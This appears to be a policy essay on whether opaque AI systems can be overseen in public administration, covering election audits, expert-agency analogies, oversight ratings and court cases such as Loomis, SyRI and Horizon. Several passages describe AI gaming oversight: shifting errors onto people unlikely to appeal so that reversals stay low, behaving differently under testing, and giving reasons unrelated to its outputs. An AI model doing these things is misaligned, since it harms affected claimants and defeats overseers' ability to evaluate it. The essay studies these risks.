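A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots. It continues until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until people have counted every ballot. Its "risk limit" is the highest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit, whether the cause was a bug, hacking or human error. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) reports that Colorado began routine statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

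Suppose a computer reports that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. The auditors choose a risk limit of 5% and start with a score of 1. They draw ballots at random and read them aloud. For each A ballot they multiply the score by 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1, and for each B ballot by 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. They confirm the result if the score reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. If it doesn't, they keep drawing, and may end up counting every ballot.

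If the race was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the score by 1.1 as by 0.9, so the average score stays at 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one euro and can't borrow. She has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros, because otherwise she would have more than one euro on average. The auditors therefore have at most a 5% chance of confirming a tie as a win for A, and even less if A lost.

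If the computer's report is accurate, the score tends to grow. With a margin m, written as a fraction, each ballot adds on average

½(1 + m) ln(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) ln(1 − m) ≈ m² / 2

to the logarithm of the score. The audit ends when that logarithm reaches ln(1 / risk limit), so

expected number of ballots ≈ 2 ln(1 / risk limit) / m².

With a 5% risk limit, the top of the fraction is about 6. A 10-point margin needs about 6 / 0.01 = 600 ballots, a 5-point margin about 2,400, and a 1-point margin about 60,000. The number hardly depends on how many people voted, so 600 ballots would be enough for a 10-point margin in a large city or a whole country.

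The formula comes from *BRAVO* (2012), by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, according to *ClipAudit* (2017), which compares BRAVO with a rival method. For a 20-point margin and a 10% risk limit, the formula gives 115 ballots, while simulations needed 119 on average. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) recalculated the BRAVO sample sizes by a different method. The largest difference was 190 ballots, or 0.41%, for a 1-point margin.

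The formula assumes that every ballot has a valid vote for one of the two candidates, that auditors draw only a small share of all ballots, and that the reported margin is about right. If A won by much less than the computer reported, a BRAVO audit will usually turn into a full hand count, even though A won. The formula gives the average number of ballots needed. Ottoboni and colleagues found that a sample of this size is enough only slightly more than half the time, and that auditors need two to four times as many ballots for about a 90% chance of finishing.

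Even so, the work is often manageable. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated that hand-checking about 1% of ballots in the 2016 US presidential election would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the result in 42 states, if the reported results were correct. A German election would be harder to audit because small differences in party votes can change who gets a seat.

The audit relies on the paper ballots, so if someone swaps them beforehand, it will confirm the forged result. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021) therefore say in *MINERVA* that elections also need voters to verify their paper ballots, and need separate checks that officials have looked after them properly.

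A risk-limiting audit might not satisfy the German Court. Any citizen can watch people draw and read ballots, and Ottoboni and colleagues say their version could in principle be done with dice, a pencil and paper. But Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020), a report on a 2018 trial audit, found that running one still took some expertise. A citizen who does not follow the gambling argument would have to trust a statistician that 600 ballots are enough. A government could solve this by giving voters a right to demand a full hand count, which needs no statistics.

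Computer scientists have also designed audits that require less trust. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones et al., 2011) proposed publishing the computer's record of every vote, separately for each contest. Anyone could then add up the votes, while auditors compared a random sample of the records with the paper ballots. The design hides the link between records and ballots so that nobody can work out how a neighbour voted.

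With such checks, the counting software could be a neural network that no human understands. Voters would check the paper, auditors would draw the sample after the computer reported its result, and a wrong result would very probably lead to a hand count. Neither the voters nor the auditors would need to know how the network read the ballots.

Other public systems are harder to design this way. An election audit only has to confirm who won, so a few miscounted ballots don't matter if they leave the winner unchanged. A benefits office could also have people decide a random sample of cases again, but a good average would not help the woman who lost her disability support if her own case was decided wrongly. Doctors may also disagree about whether she can work, while almost anyone can read a cross on a ballot paper.

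A grid operator could instead fit power lines with simple devices that disconnect them at a fixed load, whatever the AI orders. Engineers could test these devices without studying the AI, and an inspector could check that nobody had changed the limit. The devices would prevent some of the AI's worst mistakes, but they would not show whether it was running the grid well.

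## Whether the case for expert agencies carries over to AI

If the public may rely on a central bank whose work it cannot follow, perhaps it may also rely on an AI system it cannot follow. The bus driver can't follow the reasoning of the people who set her mortgage rate. She relies on them because they know more economics than she does and have a tolerable record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes some AI systems in similar terms. They have more expertise in their field than their users and can be highly reliable, though outsiders often cannot trace their reasoning, as with human experts. Some also avoid human biases and fatigue. Someone who trusts the bank but refuses to trust a more accurate machine seems inconsistent.

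*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as a familiar kind of technology, such as a product or a platform, and end up with contradictory rules. Treating AI as a kind of expert agency could be the same mistake. It is safer to ask which features make it reasonable to rely on an agency, and whether an AI system has them.

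### What makes an agency reliable

Central bankers know more than their overseers but reason in much the same way. Rost gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which few people will read but a diligent reader could follow. An AI model, however, may reach its result by steps that no reader could follow. It can usually write a fluent explanation, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people may trust an AI system merely because it appears to explain itself, even when the explanation is random and unrelated to its output.

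Agencies also face criticism from rival experts. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that depending on experts is rational because experts question one another. In 2001 Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson could choose between experts by looking at how they fare in debate, whether other experts agree with them, their track records and their conflicts of interest. Rost argues that these tests can't be applied to the most capable AI, because it has no community of peers. This is too strong for most of the software that governments use now, because a doctor can examine a welfare claimant and an engineer can criticise a grid controller's choices. It applies better to a system whose solutions no human expert would have thought of. Other AI models could act as rivals, but models trained on much the same data may share the same mistakes.

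An agency's results are often visible. Statisticians outside the central bank publish the inflation rate, and anybody can notice a blackout. Results are less informative when the system affects how they are measured. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and its managers judge its AI model by how many refusals a tribunal reverses. If 40% of those people appeal and win, the tribunal reverses 400 refusals. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on people who are too ill to appeal, and only 5% appeal and win, it reverses 50, although the office has made just as many mistakes. A model trained to keep reversals low could shift its mistakes onto people who are unlikely to appeal without anyone intending it. Rost worries that a much more capable system could also anticipate its overseers' measures and shape them.

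The threat of dismissal influences how officials behave. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable for misconduct, and warns against treating software agents as their equivalent. An office can switch off a bad model, but the replacement may come from the same supplier and have the same fault. The threat of dismissal or a fine has to fall on the people who chose the model, built it or ignored its mistakes.

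Professional norms restrain officials when nobody is watching. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it within sixteen days and resigned at once. The Roman arrangement worked partly because a dictator lived among people who expected him to give the power back and could punish him if he didn't. An AI model has no colleagues whose respect it could lose. Training can give it something like norms, but a company usually chooses them. Abiri compares this arrangement with Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such a body can make the decisions fairer, but that doesn't explain why a company should have the power to make them.

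Finally, agencies act slowly and within a mandate. The Fed schedules eight meetings a year, which gives critics time to object between decisions. An AI system can repeat a mistake in thousands of cases before anyone complains. An operator could slow it down or limit what it may do, though this would make it somewhat less useful. Limits also tend to loosen when a system performs well. Rost describes three ways limits could loosen. Legislators could hand over more tasks because the earlier ones went well, a crisis could push the system beyond its mandate, or the boundary between two tasks could be too vague to enforce.

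AI systems could therefore have some of these features, such as visible results and a narrow mandate, if governments choose their uses carefully. The features that depend on being a person among other people are harder to reproduce in AI.

### How checks can fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He calls this cognitive comparability. Rawls assumed that citizens could follow the justifications for their laws, and Raz's theory requires people to be able to assess an authority's record.

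Rost tests the assumption with six conditions, and holds that an arrangement has to meet all of them:

- **Legitimacy.** The people it binds can understand and could accept the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability.** It meets Bovens's three requirements of information, debate and consequences.
- **Corrigibility.** People can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination.** The people it affects can contest and control its power. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree under even a kind master, because he could interfere with them whenever he liked.
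- **Subsidiarity.** Power lies at the lowest level of government that can do the job.
- **Institutional resilience.** If one part fails, the rest keeps working.

He then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited task, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions can override it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Even assuming that the system is at least trying to do its job, Rost finds deep failures on four conditions. He thinks better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience, for example by having courts enforce the system's mandate and several AI systems check one another, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. He treats most of the problems with accountability and corrigibility as technical ones that researchers might solve.

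His most useful idea is that the checks on a central bank work separately, while the same checks on an AI system can fail together. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still ask it hard questions and refuse to reappoint its head. But legislators who cannot evaluate an AI system cannot tell whether its explanation is honest, whether its answers are adequate or whether it should be replaced.

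Suppose an agency makes 1,000 bad decisions, and three separate checks each catch 80% of those that reach them. Only 8 get past all three (1,000 × 0.2³). If the overseers cannot evaluate the system at all in 100 of the 1,000 cases, every check misses those 100, and about 107 bad decisions get through (100 + 900 × 0.2³). A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the 8 to fewer than 2, but the 107 only to about 101. A government in the second situation would gain more by improving its ability to evaluate the system than by adding another check.

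One objection is that Rost guarantees failure by applying democratic standards to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal an assumption in the theories. This only partly answers the objection, because he calls a gap in capability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, which makes it nearly true by definition that the checks fail there. His argument does not establish how close present systems are to that point.

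### Rost's ratings of six arrangements

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost applies the six conditions to arrangements that existed in early 2026. He lists the arrangements roughly in order of capability asymmetry, starting where overseers are closest to understanding the systems. The exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He rates its nuclear work because people often propose it as a model for AI.

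| Condition | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
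| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, does best. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, most of them for radiology, and it can order recalls. It also lets a manufacturer specify in advance how a device may change after approval, and requires a new review for any change outside those limits. The UK institute, which tests advanced models for the government, fails on corrigibility because it could not make companies hand over a model or stop them releasing one. Under the voluntary commitments, companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results.

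Legitimacy and non-domination are more consistently under strain than corrigibility and resilience. According to Rost, this is because people need to understand a decision before they can accept its reasons or contest it, while a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. If so, governments could secure the power to stop a system without waiting for researchers to explain it.

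Rost also finds that the kind of opacity changes as the gap widens. Trade secrecy hides sentencing software, but legislators could lift it by requiring disclosure. The FDA could understand each device but has too many to review. Engineers turn the EU Act's words about fairness into technical standards that the public rarely sees. More openness only partly helps with these problems. Nobody can measure an AI model's abilities the way nuclear inspectors measure uranium. Advanced models may behave differently when tested, and when companies grade themselves, there is no outside evaluator for disclosure to inform. Rost says disclosure stops helping when systems or companies can respond to it strategically, though his summary also lists the measurement problem among those that disclosure cannot solve.

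If he is right, disclosure should still make it possible to oversee a very capable climate model that does not react to its overseers, but it might not work for a less capable model that reacts to being tested. A welfare model that only calculates scores would probably be easier to oversee than an AI agent that could recognise an inspection.

Rost acknowledges the limits of this work. He made all 36 ratings himself and names several that another analyst might reverse. Six cases cannot show what causes what, and the comparison is confounded because the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions. The FDA has regulated since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Ordering the cases by the age of the institutions would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by capability. Without the voluntary commitments and the IAEA, the number of strained or failing ratings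 runs 3, 1, 3, 4, which shows no clear trend. Rost also runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, so he has some stake in the problem being important. The ratings are better evidence that strong legal powers help than that capability undermines oversight.

### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful. The legislators who create expert agencies and the judges who review them usually know less than the agencies' staff, and agencies sometimes drift from their purpose. Administrative law, the law governing how agencies act, developed to handle both problems. Caputo thinks it could also guide decisions about delegating work to AI, including AI governance.

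Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and must be explicit if it wants to delegate a major question. People might similarly keep some decisions for themselves, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they apply, and an AI system presumably should not have the last word on what its own rules mean either. Agencies must invite comments before making many rules, and Caputo would require AI systems to take human comments into account.

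Checking how a decision was made can partly make up for not understanding it. An American judge may be unable to say whether a pollution limit is right, but she can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it invented afterwards. Caputo would demand the same from AI. He suggests that examining a model's internal workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes out, might even give people more insight into its decisions than they can get into an official's.

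Caputo has a point about access, since an auditor can copy a model and give it the same case a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which she can't do with an official. But access is useful only if she can interpret what she finds. If a model reports reasons that did not produce its answer, it fails the test that courts apply to agencies, and a judge may not notice. Caputo's claim is most plausible for simple statistical tools, which experts can usually examine and correct.

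Caputo's examples are also modest. In one, AI proposes the capability level at which a company must run full safety tests. In another, it decides where to send the people who search for flaws in a model. Humans would approve the final threshold and any large shift of resources. An expert could still recognise a foolish proposal in these cases, so Rost's argument gives little reason to object to them. Rost and Caputo disagree mainly about what happens once experts can no longer recognise foolish proposals.

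Tucker warns in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that judges cannot make up for an agency's lack of democratic support. Likewise, good procedures for an AI system would not show that voters had agreed to use it.

### Agencies that do not understand their own models

Human agencies already rely on models that work badly or that few of their staff understand. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024), a former Fed chair, reviewed the tools of one of the world's most respected central banks. He found that some key software was out of date and that the Bank's main economic model, COMPASS (unrelated to the COMPAS sentencing software), had "significant shortcomings", according to The Independent's *Bank of England staff use ‘out-of-date’ software to make economic forecasts*.

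The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) takes the objection further by describing the human decision-making that government already runs on as a kind of algorithm, arguably more complex than the digital kind and more open to abuse. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) concludes that officials should ask in each case whether a digital system would work better than the people it would replace.

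This is a good reply to anyone who demands that somebody understand every component of a government. But Bernanke found neglected software and a flawed model, not a model that nobody could understand. An outsider diagnosed the problem, and other outsiders then tested his diagnosis. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review and identified further failings. The Bank of England's *Response* explains that its staff use several models and apply their own judgement to the results, so an error in one model need not determine the interest rate. The Bank case supports relying on an imperfect model when outsiders can criticise it and officials can overrule it, and it might support relying on an opaque model under the same conditions.

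### Three roles for AI

Whether the analogy holds depends on what the AI does.

When AI advises officials, the public still relies on a human agency, so the case for agencies largely carries over. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) reports that the ECB already uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess its risks. Mustacchi argues that a human signature on the decision offers less assurance than it seems to, because whoever selects the evidence can shape the reasoning that follows. She wants an institution to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what weaknesses they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, also suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more than having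 a person in the process, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

The analogy with expert agencies weakens if officials cannot judge the advice, or if the public cannot tell who made the judgement. Pamuk reports that in the "Catch and Revoke" case, the government first cited a 1952 immigration law to justify the visa decisions and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Officials formally made the decisions, but a student could not tell whether a person had considered the grounds.

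When AI decides within rules that people have set, it is in the agency's position, and the analogy holds only for some tasks. Rost suggests limiting the most capable systems to areas where people can judge the results. A grid controller could qualify, because anyone can notice a blackout. A system that refuses disability claims is a poor fit, because its mistakes are easy to miss and each one harms a particular person. The welfare office could still use AI to approve clear cases and pass the rest to caseworkers, so that the system never makes a refusal that someone has to defend. Auditors would have to check that the quick approvals did not favour some groups.

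When officials regulate AI built by companies, the case for expert agencies applies to the regulator. Its staff can explain themselves to parliament, lose their jobs and face criticism from outside experts, so the public could rely on it much as it relies on a bank supervisor. But a bank supervisor can read a bank's accounts, while an AI regulator's own experts may be unable to fully evaluate the systems it oversees. Parliament could give the regulator the legal power to demand access and block a release, which would fix the weakness behind the UK institute's worst rating, but legislation could not close the gap in understanding.

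The regulator would probably turn to AI for help. *Nobody's Decision* (Heidelberg, 2026) argues that controlling AI will require AI, which raises the question of who controls the controller. The regulator would then be taking advice from a system it might not understand, and would need to keep the kind of records that Mustacchi asks central banks to keep.

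## Reasons, appeals and human review as safeguards

A welfare office can tell a claimant that it has refused her claim, show her the data it used, hear her objections and reverse the refusal without anyone understanding how its model scored her. These safeguards have long protected people from officials, whose minds nobody can inspect either, so they are an obvious substitute for understanding the model.

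How well these safeguards work depends on what went wrong. If the model read another patient's medical letter, the claimant can spot the mistake as soon as she sees her file. If the ministry trained the model to treat anyone who worked last year as fit for work, her lawyer can argue that this criterion is unlawful, provided somebody tells them about it. But the file and the criterion may both be right, and the model may still have drawn a bad conclusion. She can't find that mistake by studying the refusal, so somebody has to look at her medical evidence and decide again.

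In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which also concerned disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out how courts should decide how much procedure a person is due. They must weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the government stopped his payments. He lost, partly because the Court thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable and that a hearing afterwards would be enough. An opaque model makes this weighing harder. The office may know how often the model is wrong on average, but a hearing will do little to correct a mistake in one case if the official can only repeat the model's score.

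### Hard look review

American courts also examine how agencies reach general decisions, an approach called "hard look" review. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the decision because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the judges could notice without engineering expertise.

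Courts can sometimes also tell when an agency hides its real reason. In 2018 the US commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Emails and other records showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department to make the request. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived.

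Caputo hopes that similar rules could govern AI systems that make decisions. They would work well for reviewing a decision to use such a system. A judge could ask whether the ministry tested its scoring model on people with mental illness, considered a simpler model and answered the objections it received. In a 1977 case about smoked fish, an American appeals court rejected a food safety rule partly because the agency had not shown the public the scientific data behind it. A ministry that kept its test results secret could lose for the same reason.

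The judges in the census case compared the official reason with what people had written to one another beforehand. This method is much weaker for a single score, because a welfare model that scores a claim leaves no such correspondence, and any reasoning it writes out may have had nothing to do with the score.

### State v. Loomis and the secret score

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included bar charts from COMPAS, the commercial risk model, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating, refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

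In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score because the company behind it kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and his criminal record. It also accepted that the judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

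The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include written warnings, for example that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies suggest the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

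Access to his data let Loomis challenge a wrong entry in his criminal record, but not show that the model weighed a correct entry badly. The warnings do not help judges much either, because they advise caution without specifying how much to adjust a score or in which direction. Rost cites research by Dressel and Farid, who found that COMPAS was barely better than untrained volunteers at predicting who would reoffend. This finding is more useful to a judge than a general warning, and researchers reached it without seeing the formula, by comparing predictions with what happened.

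### The Dutch court that refused to take the state's word

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. A 2014 law let public bodies pool data about people, including their work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits. SyRI applied a risk model to this data to pick out people for investigation. The government did not publish the model or its indicators, arguing that cheats would adapt their behaviour. It did not inform the people whose data it processed unless an investigation followed. Officials had used SyRI only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods.

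A group of civil rights organisations sued, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a good reason to use new technology. But it said the government had not given it enough information to check the official description of SyRI, including the claim that the system did not use self-learning methods. People could not find out how the model worked or defend themselves against a risk report, and the court saw a danger that SyRI would unintentionally discriminate against poor people and immigrants. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

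The Dutch judges understood SyRI no better than the Wisconsin judges understood COMPAS, but they held the secrecy against the government. They did not have to establish that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. A court can always rule this way, because it only has to recognise that it has too little information to judge. This approach works best against secrecy. If a ministry disclosed everything about a neural network and the judges still could not check it, they would have to decide whether full disclosure was enough.

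### What an explanation must contain in the EU

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check said she was not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not want to reveal how it had assessed her, citing trade secrets.

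The Court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The agency might satisfy the law by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If it claims that something is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest against hers. Austrian law had generally denied access to trade secrets, but the Court held that a country may not settle the question in advance.

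A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a result. An operator can produce one for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again. Suppose a welfare model needs 50 points to approve a claim and gives a woman's claim 46. The office changes "last specialist appointment: 14 months ago" to "2 months ago" and the score rises to 53. The office can truthfully tell her this even though nobody knows why the date affects the score. If she did see a specialist two months ago, she can correct her file and get the claim approved.

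However, the method gives the operator a lot of freedom. If the model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about her, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible combinations of changes. Many may reverse the decision, and the office chooses which to mention. It could suggest something easy, such as seeing a doctor, and leave out that the model would also have approved her if she had lived in another district. The duty to explain the principles actually applied should prevent this, but only if someone can tell that the explanation is selective.

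Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or rights. The listed uses include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not the running of power grids. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A welfare office could meet this duty by saying that a caseworker refused the claim because of the model's score and a particular medical report. It would not have to explain how the model works internally.

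Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems will probably start later. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. The postponement did not mention Article 86 itself. Until the definitions apply, an organisation can argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk. People who want an explanation before then will do better to rely on data protection law, which already applies. The rights under Article 86 and data protection law are both narrower than the moral right to explanation that some philosophers defend.

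### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Horizon was the accounting software that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Many said the shortfalls were not real. The Post Office often prosecuted them itself, and over 900 people were wrongly convicted, according to Dillon in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

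One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, in southern England. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her defence team complained that it had not received all the Horizon data it needed, but judges refused to stop the case. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. She had a charge sheet, a lawyer, an expert witness, a jury and a right of appeal, which are more procedural protections than welfare claimants get.

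English law also helped the prosecution. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The accused would have to find that evidence, but Fujitsu had the error logs. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, explains that an earlier law, from 1984, required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law.

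A computer can be right almost all the time and still be poor evidence of a crime. Suppose a country has 10,000 branches. Each year, managers steal from the till in 20 of them, and a software fault creates false shortfalls in another 20. The software is right about 99.8% of branches, but half the managers with a shortfall are innocent. The presumption that computers work correctly encourages a court to focus on the 99.8% rather than the half who are innocent.

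It is not clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, it was not quoted in any known subpostmaster's case, though it is very hard to rebut. Some lawyers argue that the convictions would have failed under the existing law if the Post Office had disclosed the Horizon faults it knew about. Later court findings partly support this view. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the software. In 2024 Parliament passed a special law cancelling most of the remaining convictions.

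Horizon was secret and badly run, but it was not incomprehensible, since engineers could find its bugs. The safeguards failed anyway because the courts relied on the accuser, which controlled nearly all the evidence about whether the computer was right. With a neural network, the accused might get every record and still be unable to show that a particular output was wrong.

### Reforming the presumption

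The British government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the 1984 rule, and in March she proposed a milder version, under which courts would accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the first proposal but still called for an urgent change in the law. Before the March debate the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, met several of the peers behind the proposal and favoured dealing with the problem through court procedure rules instead. Chakrabarti then withdrew the milder version too.

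The government worries that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, since almost every criminal case now includes phone records, bank data or camera footage. But according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister had told him in a letter that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules. He pointed out that their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how an accused person could challenge a system without proper access to it.

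According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof for every computer. It approved amendments meant to make prosecutors follow existing law on computer records, and passed them to ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. These amendments would not abolish the presumption, and procedure rules probably couldn't, because the presumption is judge-made law. In its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee accepts that its rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because judge-made law settles that too.

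The first case about Capture, an older Post Office program that ran on floppy disks, has reached the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, complained in March that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption fits AI particularly badly. A face recognition program that names the wrong man may be working as its makers intended, because it only estimates how alike two faces are. Courts need to know how often it is wrong on pictures like the one in the case. Chakrabarti's milder proposal would have let them ask, because it concerned whether the evidence was reliable rather than whether the machine had a fault.

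### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Many laws address opaque systems by requiring a person to be involved in the decision. EU data protection law generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows them, it usually gives people a right to have a human reconsider the decision. This approach assumes that the human will notice when the machine is wrong.

The experimental evidence on human review is not encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the scans, and most could evidently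 have assessed many of these cases correctly on their own.

Officials may not be especially prone to trusting algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and did not follow the algorithm more. But the experiments only compared trust in the two sources, so people may still trust both too much.

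Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores the risk to children reported to a child protection hotline. Staff see the score and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the model alone would have led the county to investigate Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the staff's own decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

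Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened it when the AI was better. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, since governments have the strongest reason to use AI where it outperforms their staff.

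Some simple arithmetic explains how review can make things worse. Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300 mistakes. Reviewers look at every claim, correct a quarter of the mistakes and wrongly overturn 2% of the good decisions. They fix 75 and spoil 194, so the number of mistakes rises to 419. In general, if the model is wrong in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its mistakes, reviewing helps only if they wrongly overturn less than

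e × c / (1 − e)

of the good decisions. Here that is 0.03 × 0.25 / 0.97, or about 0.8%. Few human reviewers are likely to be that careful.

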